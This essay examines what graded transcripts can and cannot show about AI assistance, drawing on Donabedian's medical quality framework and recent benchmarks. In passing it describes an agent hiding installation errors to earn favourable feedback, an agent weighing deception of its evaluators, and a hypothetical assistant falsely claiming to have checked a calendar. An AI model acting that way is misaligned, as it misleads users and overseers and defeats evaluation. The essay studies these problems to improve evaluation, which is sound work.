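# What a single transcript cannot show about the quality of AI assistance

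## How AI transcripts are graded and how medicine measures quality

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers written requests and, in newer products, also carries out tasks with other software. Developers and researchers mostly judge assistants from transcripts. A transcript is the stored record of one conversation or one agent run, which is a task the assistant works through in many steps. It contains the messages and any logged tool calls and their results. Transcript grading means scoring that record against criteria. The grader can be a person or a judge model, which is a language model instructed to grade another model's transcript.

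Medical researchers were in a similar position decades earlier, because they studied how well doctors practised mainly from patients' records. The usual starting point is Avedis Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (2005), a reprint of a 1966 paper that divides evidence about quality into structure, process and outcome.

In an invented conversation, a woman writes that she has had a dry cough for five weeks and asks whether she should worry. The assistant asks whether she has coughed up blood, lost weight, run a fever or become short of breath, whether she smokes, and what medicines she takes. She says she has had none of these symptoms, doesn't smoke, and takes only a blood pressure tablet that a doctor started her on two months ago. The assistant explains that coughs often linger after a cold, that asthma and reflux are other common causes, and that some blood pressure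 tablets cause a dry cough. It advises her to see her doctor within a week or so and mention the tablet, not to stop taking it on her own, and to get help the same day if she coughs up blood or struggles to breathe. She thanks the assistant, and the conversation ends.

A grader with medical training can score whether the assistant asked about the warning signs, spotted the tablet, gave advice that matched the urgency, and wrote clearly enough for a lay reader to follow. But the grader can't tell from the transcript whether she had lost weight without noticing, or whether the calm answer led her to put off a visit she would otherwise have made. If she did go, the transcript doesn't show what the doctor found or whether the cough stopped.

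### Raters, rubrics and judge models

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, sorts graders into code, models and people. Code suits exact checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Human experts supply the reference standard, but they are slow and expensive. Judge models can grade large volumes of open-ended text, but their grades can vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against human grades. Anthropic also advises letting a judge model answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information, as it would if asked whether the woman's cough cleared up.

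Most judge models work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. For the cough, one criterion might credit the assistant for asking about blood, and another might penalise it for telling her to stop taking the tablet. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, against 41,180 criteria. Of these, 28,962 described content to show and 12,218 described content to avoid. The rubrics came from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria. The model GPT-4.1 assessed each criterion in a separate request.

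They also compared the judge model's grades with physicians' on a sample of 3,000 responses with 6,200 physician grades. The model's macro-F1 was 0.707. An F1 score combines how often a grader is right when it gives a verdict with the share of cases deserving that verdict that it finds. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met". Perfect agreement would score 1, and tossing a coin would score 0.5 or a little less. So the judge model agrees with physicians well above chance but still disagrees with them on many individual criteria.

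Some of the error in a grade comes from the rubric or the test set-up. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected an answer of 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991. After researchers fixed such faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95%.

### A reply, a conversation or an agent run

A grader has to decide how much of a conversation to score. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of judge models and clinicians assessing medical chatbots, the judge prompt includes the whole conversation but has the judge score only the last reply. In the cough example, a judge following that rule would score the advice and give no separate credit for the questions that made it possible. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* traces a bias in training to the same practice. Human raters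 who see replies in isolation reward immediate answers, because the benefit of a clarifying question appears only later in the conversation.

Scoring the whole conversation catches steps taken in the wrong order, which an average of scores for single replies cannot do. *All Required, In Order* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a call about insurance cover in which the assistant states a patient's copay correctly and afterwards asks for confirmation of the patient's identity. Each reply looks fine, but the call breaches US privacy rules because the identity check had to come before the disclosure. The paper's method splits a conversation into phases and records for each phase j its start s_j, its finish e_j and a verdict v_j of 1 or 0. A conversation passes only if v_j = 1 for every required phase and e_i < s_j for every safety-critical pair in which phase i must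 precede phase j.

The transcript of an agent run also includes its tool calls. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but a grader checks the airline's database to find out whether a reservation exists.

### An example from 2026

Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026), all at Amazon, built *PatientAgentBench*, one of the more thorough rubric-based benchmarks for health assistants. They generated 1,200 fictional patients, each with a medical record, a story and a personality such as anxious or terse. One language model plays the patient. The model under test plays a primary-care assistant with 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and requesting refills. It receives the patient's record but not the story, so it has to ask what is wrong.

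Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then score the full conversation, including tool calls, from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. The dimensions rest on 102 criteria, which are the same for every conversation. A 3 counts as a pass. Certain failures, such as missing an emergency or inventing patient data, force a 1 on clinical safety. The overall score is a weighted mean, Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ, where sᵢ is the score on a dimension and wᵢ is its weight. Clinical safety counts most, with a weight of 2.0, and conversational quality least, with 0.9. Task completion has a weight of 1.0, triage and clinical helpfulness have 1.4 apiece, and workflow accuracy has 1.6, which brings the total to 8.3.

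The 12,000 conversations covered ten models. Pass rates ranged from 93% to 100% on task completion, which meant doing what the patient asked, but from 32% to 88% on triage, which meant finding out how urgent a case was and recommending the right level of care. Typically, an agent failed by processing a routine request, such as a refill, without asking enough about the patient's health. A grader who checked only task completion would have missed most of the difference between the models.

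The judge models also receive the patient's hidden story, so they can mark an assistant down for failing to draw out something the patient never mentioned. Graders of real conversations seldom have comparable information.

The reliability of the judge models is less clear. Eight licensed clinicians scored 75 of the conversations, and the judge models' scores fell within one point of theirs in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the dimension. Clinicians came within one point of each other in 63% to 93%. That agreement is respectable, but one point can separate a pass (3) from a fail (2). On clinical safety, the judge models' scores averaged 0.95 points lower than the clinicians'. Vatanparvar and colleagues consider it better to err on the strict side in healthcare, which is fair, but the gap means that safety pass rates depend heavily on who grades. The two judge models also ranked first and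 second among the ten models tested, at 4.25 and 4.22, narrowly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.20. The transcripts carried no model names, but a judge model may still favour text in its own style, and using judge models from two developers reduces that bias without removing it.

All 102 criteria concern what the assistant did in the conversation. The case ends when the simulated patient signals that its request is resolved, so it never shows how the advice turns out.

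### Structure, process and outcome

Berwick and Fox (2016) counted 5,784 citations of Donabedian's 1966 paper through 2015, more than for any other article in its journal, and complained that interpreters often reduce it to a technocratic model. Donabedian was reviewing the methods of his day, and he had doubts about all of them.

Structure is the setting of care and the resources available for it. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists electronic medical records, the proportion of board-certified physicians and the ratio of providers to patients. Such facts are easy to collect, but their connection to good care is often weak. Donabedian noted that accreditation by itself seemed unrelated to the quality of hospital care in New York City. Process is what doctors and nurses do, from taking a history to choosing a treatment. Outcome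 is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival.

He wrote that outcomes remain "the ultimate validators of the effectiveness and quality of medical care". Few people dispute that recovery and survival are worth having, and many outcomes are concrete enough to measure. He then discussed the limits of outcomes at greater length than these strengths.

Many things besides care affect an outcome. Most lingering coughs go away, so the woman may well recover whatever the assistant told her, and comparing two helpers by their users' recoveries requires holding everything else constant. Some outcomes take decades to appear, and the people who need the appraisal have to decide before then. A poor result also shows that something went wrong, but not where. A hospital with too many deaths after surgery still has to find out whether the problem is in diagnosis, the operating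 theatre or the ward.

An outcome can also be the wrong thing to measure, because it depends both on what medicine can achieve and on whether the doctor did what medicine recommends. Evaluators often want to measure only whether the doctor followed those recommendations, and a patient with an incurable disease can die after faultless care. The value of a result can also vary with how patients live. Donabedian cites work by McDermott and colleagues on congenital hip dislocation. Fixing the joint in a given position was considered good medicine, but it could cripple Navajo patients, who spent much of their time seated on the floor or in the saddle.

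Donabedian argued for studying process because of that mixture. The evaluator takes current medical knowledge as given and asks "whether medicine is properly practiced". They can answer immediately and identify particular acts to correct. Donabedian conceded that such estimates of quality are "less stable and less final" than those based on outcomes. Someone also has to define proper practice.

That requirement caused medical researchers problems that will be familiar to anyone who has written a rubric for a judge model. Some researchers asked assessors only whether they would have treated the patient in the same way. Others wrote decision rules so complete that a computer could apply them. Detailed rules were expected to improve agreement between assessors, but Morehead and colleagues, who had run large reviews of patient records, objected that such rules force varied cases into a rigid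 frame. Donabedian thought it an open question whether the gain in reliability reduced validity. Choosing weights was also difficult. One study of general practice allotted 30 points to the clinical history, 34 to the physical examination, 26 to laboratory aids, 9 to therapy, 6 to prevention and 2 to records, for a total of 107. Donabedian called such choices arbitrary and suspected that other weights could be defended equally well.

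He also worried that care can be good in most of its parts and disastrous as a whole because of one vital error. The weighted mean in the Amazon benchmark can hide such an error. An assistant that scores 1 on clinical safety and 5 on everything else gets (2.0 × 1 + 6.3 × 5) / 8.3, or about 4.04, which is higher than the average score of six of the ten models. Vatanparvar and colleagues therefore warn against using the overall score as a safety gate and recommend inspecting each dimension separately.

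### The chain of means and ends

The line between process and outcome is not sharp. Donabedian preferred to think of a chain of events, each an end for the one before it and a means to the one after it. Even health may be a means to something further. He called the intermediate ends procedural end points and counted them under process, since they too need standards and validation.

In the cough example, the chain might begin with the assistant asking about medicines and so giving the right advice. The advice leads the woman to see her doctor, who recognises the side effect and changes the tablet, and the cough stops. A transcript covers the beginning of this chain. For the assistant's question to count as evidence of benefit, each later link has to hold, and somebody has to show that each event tends to bring about the next. Donabedian admitted that this is laborious and that researchers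 usually skip the links in between. As a result, he wrote, causal inferences weaken "in proportion to the distance separating the two events on the chain".

He offered no formula, but simple arithmetic can illustrate the loss. Suppose the chain has four links and each holds in 80% of the cases in which the earlier ones held. The good beginning then leads to the good end in 0.8⁴ of cases, or about 41%. If nobody has measured one of the links, the product is unknown, however carefully somebody has graded the first event. The good end doesn't show that the links held either, because the cough can stop without any of them.

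Evaluators can still rely on process evidence. Once trials have shown that a treatment works, they can judge care by whether doctors give it, without measuring patients' later health. AHRQ describes this as measuring elements of structure or process "with proven connections to key outcomes of interest". Donabedian allowed that conformity to accepted standards has a "conditional or interim validity" until such connections are proven. Rubric scores for AI assistants have at best that kind of validity where no one has tested how the scores relate to users' outcomes.

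### Carrying the terms over to AI assistance

| Term | In medicine | In AI assistance | In the cough example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Staff, equipment, organisation | The model, its tools, memory and product rules | Whether the assistant could look up her medicines |
| Process | History, tests, treatment | Questions, answers, tool calls | Asking about the tablet |
| Procedural end point (part of process) | A confirmed diagnosis | A finished task | An appointment in the clinic's system |
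| Outcome | Recovery, function, survival | What later happens to the user or to others | Whether the cough stops, and what she does about it |

Structure carries over easily from medicine to AI and has measurable effects. Vatanparvar and colleagues raised an assistant's overall score by 0.21 points by rewriting the instructions around a model without changing the model. Transluce evaluated how 77 model variants respond to simulated users in mental health crises. It obtained special access from three developers to study how the programming interfaces that evaluators usually test differ from the apps that most consumers use. An evaluation may miss the conditions most consumers encounter, just as a hospital inspection may miss the ward where the patients are.

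"Outcome" needs more care, because AI developers already use the word for something else. Anthropic defines it as the final state of the environment at the end of a run, such as the reservation in the airline's database. In medical terms, that is a procedural end point. The traveller may still miss the flight, or find that the trip was for the wrong week. "Impact" is used in a similarly misleading way. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored ten models on 809 metrics meant to capture whether AI supports human flourishing. A judge model scored simulated conversations, and most experts agreed with its verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The scores are decent evidence about how models behave, but they don't measure effects on people, because the conversations were simulated.

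The comparison with medicine is weaker when we consider who is being served. A family doctor has a list of patients, and a hospital has its admissions, so an evaluator can draw a sample and know what it represents. A general assistant takes any question from anyone who opens it, and the mix can change with a new feature or a news story. Donabedian distinguished the care a provider gives, the care a group of people receives, and a provider's capacity to give care, and he thought hypothetical test cases could measure capacity. Benchmarks are measures of this third kind. Vatanparvar and colleagues made two-thirds of their scenarios complicated, with several illnesses or many medicines, to challenge the models. The pass rates therefore show what the models can do with hard cases but don't estimate how often real users get good help.

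AI assistance also has fewer agreed standards than medicine. Donabedian held that a standard of care is only as valid as the profession's agreement on it. An assistant can borrow medicine's standard for a cough, but it also helps people word an apology or decide whether to leave a job, and no profession has settled what good help with those would be. Even in health, the agreement is partial. *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation*, a systematic review, found 11 frameworks for evaluating health chatbots, containing 271 distinct, relevant questions in total, and then added a framework of its own. Even after three rounds of practice, the clinicians in the Amazon study came within one point of each other on clinical helpfulness only 63% of the time. Developers now assemble panels to fill the gap, as OpenAI did with more than 80 licensed experts for *Introducing MentalHealthBench*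 (2026), but a profession may not accept a panel's standard as its own.

It is also hard to say when help ends. A hospital stay has a discharge date, but Donabedian found no natural unit for clinic visits, and researchers had settled on arbitrary windows. One team used the first visit plus 14 days, and another used the four weeks after the initial examination. Both could rely on a patient file that later visits would add to. An assistant often has no further contact with the user, or none that anybody can connect to the earlier problem. OpenAI has begun to let US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data so that ChatGPT can keep track of what has changed (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). If the woman with the cough had connected hers, a later conversation might draw on the clinic visit and the new prescription, but they would appear in a different transcript, or in none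 if she never wrote again.

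## When a quality can and cannot be read from one transcript

Suppose two women have the conversation about the cough, word for word. One sees her doctor the following week and the other forgets. Even a skilled grader can't tell from the transcripts which woman went, because they are identical. But the grader can tell whether the assistant asked about blood, since that depends only on the words in the conversation, which are the same for both women.

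The comparison gives an exact test: a transcript settles a quality only if no two situations could share that transcript and differ in that quality. Let s stand for a whole situation, meaning the conversation and everything before, around and after it. Let T(s) be the transcript it leaves, and Q(s) the quality in question, such as whether the user came to harm. Transcripts settle Q if, for every pair of situations s and s′,

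T(s) = T(s′) implies Q(s) = Q(s′).

Q fails if even one pair breaks the rule. It can still pass for a particular transcript t if it has the same value in every situation that could have produced t. For example, accuracy usually depends on the world outside the text, but if an assistant writes that 17 × 6 is 112, a reader can tell from the text alone that this is wrong.

Philosophers call this relation supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference" and illustrates it with a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The two canvases must have the same colours and shapes, but they differ in who painted them and what they would fetch at auction, because those facts depend on more than the paint. Likewise, identical transcripts must match in the tone of their replies but can differ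 in whether the visit to the doctor happened.

The test is stricter the more situations "could" covers. If it covers corrupted logs and private codes, almost nothing passes. For grading, it is reasonable to assume that the log is genuine and complete, that words have their ordinary meaning and that established science is true, and then to include any situation that could realistically arise. A grader can then tell from the transcript that the assistant was right to say some blood pressure tablets cause a dry cough, but not whether this woman's tablet caused hers.

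Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the same structure in the training of AI systems from human feedback. In their example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. A screen without errors may mean that the agent left the system untouched, or that the installation failed and the agent hid the message. A human who interprets clean screens optimistically will reward the hiding. They prove that even when the training method correctly accounts for what the human believes, the feedback can leave it unclear which sequences of events the human values. This ambiguity disappears in some settings but is large enough in others to permit arbitrarily bad behaviour.

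More of the same evidence doesn't remove this kind of ambiguity. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision, which comes from a limited sample, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample grows. Using ten judge models instead of one will give a steadier grade for the cough conversation, but it won't help determine whether she went.

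### Evidence that falls short of an answer

A transcript that doesn't settle whether a quality is present may still be good evidence about it. Let P(Q) be the probability a grader gives to quality Q being present before reading transcript t, and P(Q | t) the probability after reading it. If the transcript settles the question, P(Q | t) is 0 or 1. If it gives inconclusive evidence, P(Q | t) differs from P(Q) but lies strictly between 0 and 1. If it gives no evidence about Q, the two probabilities are equal.

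If the woman had written that she had just booked an appointment for Thursday, she would be more likely to see a doctor than if she had written that she can't stand doctors. Neither remark would be conclusive, because people miss appointments and reluctant people change their minds. But her transcript gives almost no evidence about whether the assistant would give a man with the same cough the same advice.

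The transcript also doesn't show how far a remark should move the probability. Finding that out requires comparing what users write with what they later do. Until someone has done that, a grader who treats "booked for Thursday" as strong evidence is relying on general experience of people rather than measurement, though that experience may be sound.

### Four reasons for failing the test

Some qualities depend on later events. The woman sent her last message before anyone could know whether she would see her doctor or whether the cough would stop, so two situations can match up to that point and differ afterwards.

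Other qualities depend on outside facts that are already true during the conversation but that nobody has recorded. For instance, the woman's tablet may or may not be of the type that causes coughs. Another such fact is what the model "believes" about a claim it makes, which is part of its internal state and may not be revealed in the messages.

A quality can also depend on what would have happened without the assistant. Suppose a researcher follows up with the woman and learns that she saw her doctor on the Tuesday. She might have gone that day anyway. Even a complete record of later events would not show what she would have done that week if she hadn't consulted the assistant. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about a four-week study of chatbot users, in which heavier voluntary use was associated with worse outcomes. The researchers had not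 randomly assigned the amount of use, so the association doesn't establish that the extra use caused the worse outcomes.

Finally, some qualities are patterns across many conversations. An assistant that praises one user's business plan may be right to, but if it praises every plan, it is flattering people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, says that Anthropic provides more specific guidelines partly because it can see patterns that "individual conversations may not reveal". *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of how models behave in casual social conversation, uses exchanges of at most five turns and acknowledges that these can't capture long-term interaction patterns or features such as notifications and time limits.

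Many of the qualities people care about most cannot be read from one transcript, for several reasons at once. For example, saying that a conversation harmed someone means that something bad happened later and that it would not have happened, or would have been milder, without the conversation.

### Ten qualities put to the test

| Quality | One transcript ... | Reason for failing | Two situations that could share the transcript |
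|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of the wording | settles it | None | None |
| Self-contradiction | settles it | None | None |
| Asking about a given symptom | settles it | None | None |
| Factual accuracy | settles some claims and is evidence on others | Outside facts | The clinic opens at eight, as the assistant said, or it has changed its hours |
| Honesty | is evidence | Outside facts | The model states a falsehood by mistake, or against its own belief |
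| Helpfulness | is evidence | Outside facts, later events, comparison | The advice prompts a visit, or she had already booked one |
| Follow-through | is evidence, often weak | Later events | She mentions the tablet to her doctor, or forgets |
| Reliance | is evidence, often weak | Later events, comparison | She drops a plan to ring a nurse because of the answer, or never had one |
| Downstream harm | is evidence, often weak | Later events, comparison | Waiting a week lets an illness worsen, or makes no difference |
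| Equal treatment | leaves it almost untouched | Pattern over many conversations | A man with the same cough gets the same advice, or a more urgent referral |

The table's verdicts depend on how the evaluator defines each quality. "Tone" in the table means how the wording would strike an ordinary reader. This woman may have found a calm reply dismissive, but her reaction is a fact outside the transcript. "Helpfulness" has two common meanings that people often confuse. A rubric can define it as giving relevant, clear and complete advice, and an evaluator can see most of that in the text. The table uses the ordinary meaning, which is that the reply actually helped the person.

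Measures that seem closely related can also require different evidence. *What Social Media Teaches Us* distinguishes an assistant repeatedly endorsing a user (system behaviour) from the user asking it for advice more often (a change in use) and from the user becoming less satisfied with human relationships (a reported outcome). A single transcript can show one endorsement. A series of transcripts is needed to show that endorsement has become habitual or that requests for advice have increased, and the user has to be asked about their satisfaction with relationships.

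### Missing evidence and misread evidence

A wrong grade doesn't prove that the transcript lacked the answer, because the grader may have overlooked it. Medical researchers ran into this problem early, since a low rating could reflect poor care or only poor notes. Donabedian describes how Rosenfeld, who compared care in several hospitals, sorted the reasons for each low rating into "presumptive" faults, which could have been failures of recording, and "substantial" faults, which could not. The same distinction applies to transcripts. If a health app's log shows no question about breathlessness, the app may have asked it on a form that nobody stored. But if the log shows the assistant telling a woman to stop taking her tablets, that is a fault whatever the missing form contained.

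Rosenfeld also examined why two assessors disagreed about the same record. Nearly half the disagreements arose where the standards were ambiguous or didn't cover the case, and another quarter were about facts, because one assessor had missed an important item. These are errors in judging what the record contains, and a clearer rubric or a second reader can reduce them. For example, Anthropic's engineers corrected a grader that was rejecting properly rounded answers.

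Missing evidence needs a different remedy, which is to collect it. In a Michigan study of hospital stays, interviews with the attending physicians changed the verdict on the admission or its length in 12.6% of cases. But Morehead, who had used such interviews extensively, found that reviewers had to choose between taking a doctor's word that care had been optimal and concluding that the doctor was not telling the truth.

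A record can also contain a false entry. Lembcke had competent judges re-examine tissue samples from a hospital whose pathologist had reported overgrowth of the uterine lining in 60% to 65% of samples. The true figure was between 5% and 8%. A more careful reading of the written reports could not have revealed the error. Similarly, in the cough example, the transcript shows that the woman said she has not lost weight, but not whether this is true. Donabedian adds that a physician who reasons well from bad data may still deserve a good rating if the evaluator is assessing the reasoning. An assistant that accepts a plausible answer deserves the same allowance.

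If a grader who never misreads and applies a faultless rubric would still have to answer "Unknown", the transcript lacks the evidence, and improving the judge model will not help.

### Passing tests, returning users and a useful lie

Agent logs often contain results. For example, a coding agent changes a program, runs the project's tests and logs that they pass. If the log is genuine, it shows that those tests passed on that code, but not that the change does what the user needed, because tests cover only what their writers thought to check.

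Test results can be a poor guide to the quality of code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that grades code by running tests, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests reject working code because it lacks details that the instructions never mentioned, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those, so METR scaled the results to that figure. Even after scaling, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed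 the tests would not have been merged.

METR draws cautious conclusions from the study. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind current ones. The maintainers made their decisions by reading the code. They could see poor style, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the reported problem in the proposed change and the project around it. Much of the gap between the tests and the maintainers therefore comes from misread evidence, which a better grader could interpret correctly from a log that included the code. Even a better grader couldn't tell from that log whether the program later fails for the people who install it, because that evidence is missing.

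Now suppose the woman returns to the same conversation two weeks later and writes that her doctor changed the tablet and the cough has gone. The transcript now contains a report of the outcome, which a sensible grader will believe. But the transcript still doesn't show whether the cough would have cleared anyway, or whether she would have gone to the doctor without the assistant. It also doesn't represent users who never came back, who may have fared better or worse.

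Transcripts are much stronger evidence when the user's report concerns the conversation itself. *RealCompanion* (2026) collected the exchanges between ten people and an AI companion, a chatbot designed for friendship or emotional support. Other research on such relationships relies on interviews, surveys and forum posts, without transcripts to compare them with. In the *RealCompanion* logs, the companion opened the exchange on 217 of 430 participant-days. More than half of its messages offered ready-made replies to tap, yet only 33 of the participants' 12,795 messages reproduced one. A survey might well have missed both facts, so a transcript is the better source for them.

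The lie is the hardest of these cases. In a hypothetical variant, the assistant tells the woman that it has checked her clinic's calendar and that only tomorrow morning is free. The log contains no such check. She goes the next morning, and the doctor diagnoses pneumonia early. An evaluator who looks only at the outcome will record a success. But if the log is complete, the assistant's statement about the check was false, regardless of the outcome.

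It is harder to say whether it was a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, intending the receiver to accept it as true. Inaccuracy is a different fault, in which the belief itself is false. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates the difference with a paranoid referee who makes a wrong call because he sincerely believes in a bribe, and so is honest but not truthful. The assistant might likewise have "believed" that it had consulted a calendar. *Did you lie?* (2026), which tests lie detectors for language models, warns that different states of belief may produce the same behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* therefore checks that the model holds the belief consistently before comparing it with the statement, which takes evidence beyond the statement. A log that includes the model's reasoning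 can bring us much closer to an answer, since a model sometimes writes down its intention to mislead.

### Why a grade cannot certify good assistance

With the test in hand, the argument against relying on transcript grades alone is short.

1. To certify that assistance was good is to rule out that it was bad.
2. Assistance is good only if it left the person no worse off than they would otherwise have been.
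3. Two situations can share a transcript and differ in whether the person ended up worse off.
4. A grader who has only the transcript has no basis for grading those two situations differently.
5. So no grade based on the transcript alone can certify that assistance was good.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The cough example makes it hard to deny premise 3, that situations with the same transcript can end differently. Premise 4 holds even for judge models that give different scores on different runs, because the variation is unrelated to how the user fared. It fails when the grader also receives other information, such as the hidden patient stories in the Amazon benchmark, but then the grade is no longer based on the transcript alone.

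A single transcript can show that assistance was bad even when it cannot show that it was good. If good assistance requires both proper conduct and an acceptable result, one clear breach of conduct is enough to rule it out. For example, a call in which the assistant discloses a patient's insurance details before checking who is calling is bad assistance, whatever happens next.

That leaves premises 1 and 2 open to dispute. Someone can argue that certification doesn't require certainty, or that good assistance doesn't depend on results.

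### Can a good judge predict the outcome?

Inspectors certify lifts and examiners license drivers without ruling out every accident. On this view, a judge model only needs to predict outcomes well enough, and an experienced doctor could probably make a fair guess at the outcome from the cough transcript.

Prediction is useful, but how useful depends on how common the outcome is. In an invented example, harm follows 10 of 1,000 conversations. A judge model reads all 1,000 and flags 60% of those that lead to harm and 5% of the rest.

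| | Harm follows | No harm follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 49.5 | 55.5 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 940.5 | 944.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

On average, the judge flags 55.5 conversations per batch, and 6 of them, or about 11%, lead to harm. Four of the ten harms go unflagged, and about 0.4% of unflagged conversations lead to harm. A flag therefore raises the probability of harm from 1% to 11%, which makes it very useful for choosing whom to contact first, but it would be wrong about eight times out of nine if treated as a verdict on a single conversation. If harm were ten times rarer and the judge were just as accurate, only about 1.2% of flagged conversations would lead to harm.

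A better judge would improve these figures, up to a limit. When the same transcript can precede harm or no harm, even the best possible judge can only report how often harm follows, for instance after 11% of conversations like this one. Asking a model to play the user and act out the following week doesn't remove this limit. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), which used simulated users to study mental health support over time, concludes that simulations show what an AI system would do much better than they show what an individual would do.

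Nobody can work out the 60% and 5% figures from transcripts, because an evaluator needs to know what happened after the conversations, including the unflagged ones. Suppose the developer follows up only the flagged conversations and finds the six harms. Harm could have followed none of the other 944.5 conversations or all of them, so the overall rate lies somewhere between 0.6% and 95%. Manski studies results of this form, where weak assumptions generally give bounds and precise answers require stronger assumptions that people may dispute. If the developer assumes that unflagged conversations are no riskier than flagged ones, the upper bound falls to about 11%. That assumption sounds reasonable, but it takes for granted that the judge doesn't tend to flag the safer conversations.

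The objection is partly right. With outcome data for a fair sample of conversations, a developer could justifiably state that harm follows fewer than one in 200 unflagged conversations of a given kind. That statement would be a kind of certificate, much like a lift's, but it would cover a group of conversations and rest on the outcome data.

### Duties that concern conduct

The other reply is that good assistance doesn't depend on results, because some duties concern what the assistant does. The clearest is the duty not to deceive. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, and shouldn't tell even the white lies that many people think harmless. By that standard, the invented calendar check was wrong, even though it may have saved the woman from serious illness.

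Outcomes can't replace transcripts, because two agents can behave differently and still reach the same result. Some faults in their conduct show in the transcript but hardly at all in the outcome. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues on these grounds against benchmarks that report only pass or fail. On such a benchmark, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considers it. A coding agent that fails through a small syntax error also gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the project.

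A transcript cannot always certify that an assistant did its duty. Anthropic defines truthfulness as sincerely asserting only what Claude believes to be true, and a transcript doesn't show what Claude believes. Anthropic's standard of non-deception also forbids selective emphasis that creates a false impression, which a grader can't detect without knowing what the assistant left out. So even without premise 2 and its reference to results, a transcript can't certify that the assistant met these duties. It can certify duties whose performance is wholly visible, such as checking a caller's identity before reading out their records.

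Other duties apply across many conversations. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them could have an outsized effect on society. In any one transcript, such a nudge may look like an ordinary opinion that the user asked for.

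## Facts about the user and the situation that the transcript leaves out

Donabedian asked whether reviewers who judge care from a patient's notes are "rating the record or the care provided". A doctor may examine a patient thoroughly and write only two lines about it. Sparse notes are a fault in themselves, because keeping good notes is part of good practice. But a reviewer who has only the notes often can't tell whether the examination was careless or just poorly recorded.

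Rosenfeld distinguished presumptive faults, which may be only gaps in the notes, from substantial faults, which can't be explained that way. Hospitals with many presumptive faults also tended to have many substantial ones, so poor notes were some evidence of poor care across a whole hospital. The inference is weaker for one doctor. Clute, who studied general practitioners, held that a doctor with inadequate records could still practise very well.

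Reviewers can also ask the doctor. Interviews changed 12.6% of verdicts in the Michigan study, but some of those changes may not have been corrections, because a doctor under review has reason to remember events favourably. No other study in Donabedian's review reported what difference its interviews made. One team discarded what doctors told them unless the course of treatment or other concrete evidence supported it.

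### Checking medical records against actors

A better check is a second account of the same visit from someone with nothing to defend. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) obtained such accounts by sending trained actors to two clinics for US military veterans. Nearly all the doctors there had agreed to take part, but the actors arrived unannounced. The researchers randomly picked ten doctors at each clinic and gave each of them eight cases, covering four common conditions, for a total of 160 visits. They scored the doctors from the actors' reports, from the charts of the same visits, and from the doctors' answers to matching cases on paper. Each score was the percentage of criteria the doctor had met, and all three used the same criteria, based on national guidelines and local expert panels.

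The actors' reports produced an average of 76.2%, the written cases 71.0% and the charts 65.6%. Actors and charts described the same visits, so a difference in patients can't explain the 10.6 points between them. Oddly, a paper test came closer to what the doctors had done than their own notes did, at least on average. (Two methods can give similar averages while crediting different items.)

*Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, a larger repeat, covered 116 doctors from four medical centres, two of them private. According to UCSF (2004), the San Francisco university whose researchers developed the written cases, the actors' reports gave 73%, the charts gave 63%, and the written cases were more accurate than the charts at all four sites.

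Averages hide how a chart goes wrong. Luck, Peabody and colleagues, in *How well does chart abstraction measure quality?*, also sent actors on 160 visits to veterans' clinics, and found a mean score of 68% from the actors and 54% from the charts. The charts had a sensitivity of 70%, meaning that they recorded 70% of the necessary care that the actors reported. Their specificity was 81%, so they credited doctors with 19% of the items that the actors had not reported. Out of 100 items, of which the doctor did 68, such a chart would show

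0.70 × 68 + 0.19 × 32 ≈ 54,

which matches the chart score. The 14-point shortfall is therefore about 20 points of missing care, partly offset by about 6 points of care that the actors never saw. A reviewer can't repair a chart score by adding 14 points to it, because the two kinds of error will fall differently on different doctors.

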